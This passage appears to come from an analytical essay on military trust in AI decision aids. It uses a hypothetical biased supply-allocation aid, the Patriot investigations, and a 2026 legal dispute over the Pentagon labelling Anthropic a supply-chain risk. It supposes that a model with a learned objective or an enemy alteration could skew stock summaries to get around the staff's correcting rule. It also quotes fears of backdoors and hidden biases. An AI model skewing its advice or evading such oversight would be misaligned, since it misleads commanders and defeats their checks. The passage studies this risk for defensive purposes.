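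These investigators had advantages that a supply staff would lack. They knew the machine had been wrong, because the aircraft were friendly, and they had a strong reason to study a small number of events, each with a time and a place. Even so, two years later the answer was a list of contributing faults. If a system's advice were biased in close calls, the supply staff would have no single event to reconstruct and no agreement that anything had gone wrong.

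The case also supports the officer who expects ordinary causes. Nothing in the board's findings suggests that anyone should have asked about Patriot's aims, and a rules-based system of that generation had only the aims its designers wrote into it. With a newer aid, however, the same method could miss a model's learned preference, because an investigator who has already found poor training, a confusing display and a bad default setting can explain the failure without looking further.

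### Whether the cause matters

Perhaps officers do not need to know why an aid favors certain options. They can stop using it, either entirely or just for close calls, and let someone else investigate the cause.

The truckload example supports this reply. The aid is right about half the time in the twenty close calls, so the staff loses no accuracy by ignoring it there and sending the loads to North and South alternately. On average, ten loads will still go to the wrong sector, but five of the mistakes will favour each side. Accuracy stays at 90 percent, and the bias disappears. The officer doesn't need to know why the aid is biased, because the rule works equally well against bad stock reports, careless tuning and sabotage. If the commander wants North to have priority, the staff can change the ratio.

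Some evidence suggests that people can make this kind of adjustment. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduces operators' trust more than a large constant one, and that people keep relying on faulty automation when they know about the fault in advance. A lean that an officer knows about is a constant fault that the officer can allow for.

The alternating rule works only if the staff can still recognise a close call. If the same model also summarises the stock reports, a summary that exaggerated North's shortage would make a close case look clear, and the staff would send the load North without applying the rule. A model with a learned objective, or one that an enemy had altered, could conceivably start doing this in response to the new procedure, whereas an outdated map would not. No fielded aid is known to have done so, but the staff would need to know something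 about the cause of the bad advice to judge whether the rule would keep working.

It would also have to decide how much to switch off. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. That is sensible for separate pumps, but in a headquarters one model may recommend supplies, summarise intelligence and help to rank targets. If the cause is a bad stock report, the staff should keep using the model for everything else. If the cause is something the model learned in training, its other work is suspect too, and switching off only the supply function would deal with only the visible part of the problem.

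In the truckload example, switching the aid off doubles the number of mistakes, because the aid gets 90 loads in a hundred right and an officer working alone gets 80. If South's reports caused the problem, a new aid that read them would lean the same way. The table lists seven causes, most with different remedies, so knowing the cause matters more for repairing the damage than for halting it.

### The Pentagon's distrust of Claude

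In 2026 the US military tried to stop using an AI model because it distrusted the supplier. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can bar a supplier from defence contracts.

The government's official case against Anthropic included the fear that the company might alter its model's behaviour. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes a memo giving the government's reasons, written by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could "alter the behavior of the model" in the middle of a war, and that the department would be operating a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon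 files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, government lawyers argued that the company might alter the model before or during operations if it felt that its "red lines" were being crossed.

The suspicion was directed at the company, so it was closer to a fear of tampering than of misalignment. Michael came closer to describing a skewed aid when he told CNBC that Anthropic's policy preferences were built into Claude through its "constitution", the document the company uses to shape the model's conduct. That would count as vendor tuning in the table of causes.

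Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and that the government had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is deployed on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model first. The government had backed away from its claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left only its argument about "trust".

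The government has had more success in Washington, where Anthropic challenged a parallel designation under a different statute. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". On 25 September the court upheld the designation. It held that a supplier's restrictions can be a supply-chain risk even without hostile intent, the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not reach "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's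 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and that the case was still open in November.

Neither court was deciding whether Claude's advice was slanted, and the evidence Lin summarises contains no complaint that it was. Anthropic said, and the government did not dispute, that its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the argument over restrictions. In Lee and See's terms, trust in the model's performance held, but trust in its purpose collapsed because of emails, contract terms and press coverage. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A model whose maker had raised no concerns would have attracted no suspicion on these grounds, whatever it had learned in training.

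Evidence about the software did little to restore that trust. Lee and See cite research on organisations which found that when people think someone has violated their basic values, rules and formal guarantees do little to repair the relationship and can make it worse. A staff that suspected an aid's aims might be equally unmoved by a certificate, with some justification. The finding that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model rules out remote interference, but not a bias that was already in the model on delivery. Testers who compare a model's answers with baselines and human responses, as the Pentagon does, could miss a 60 percent preference in close calls unless they ran hundreds of them. However, because the model cannot change after delivery, officers can keep adding to the same record until a new model replaces it.

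The dispute also bears on whether a distrustful customer can simply walk away. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued in court that if the government did not trust the model, it could decide not to do business with the company, which would be less drastic than blacklisting it. Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose its vendors. But the Pentagon's own order allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. A headquarters that used the skewed aid for fifty truckloads a day over that period would send about 900 to the wrong sector, all in North's favour, unless it went back to allocating ammunition by hand. The replacement would also be a black box and, by the government's own concession, no safer as a piece of technology.
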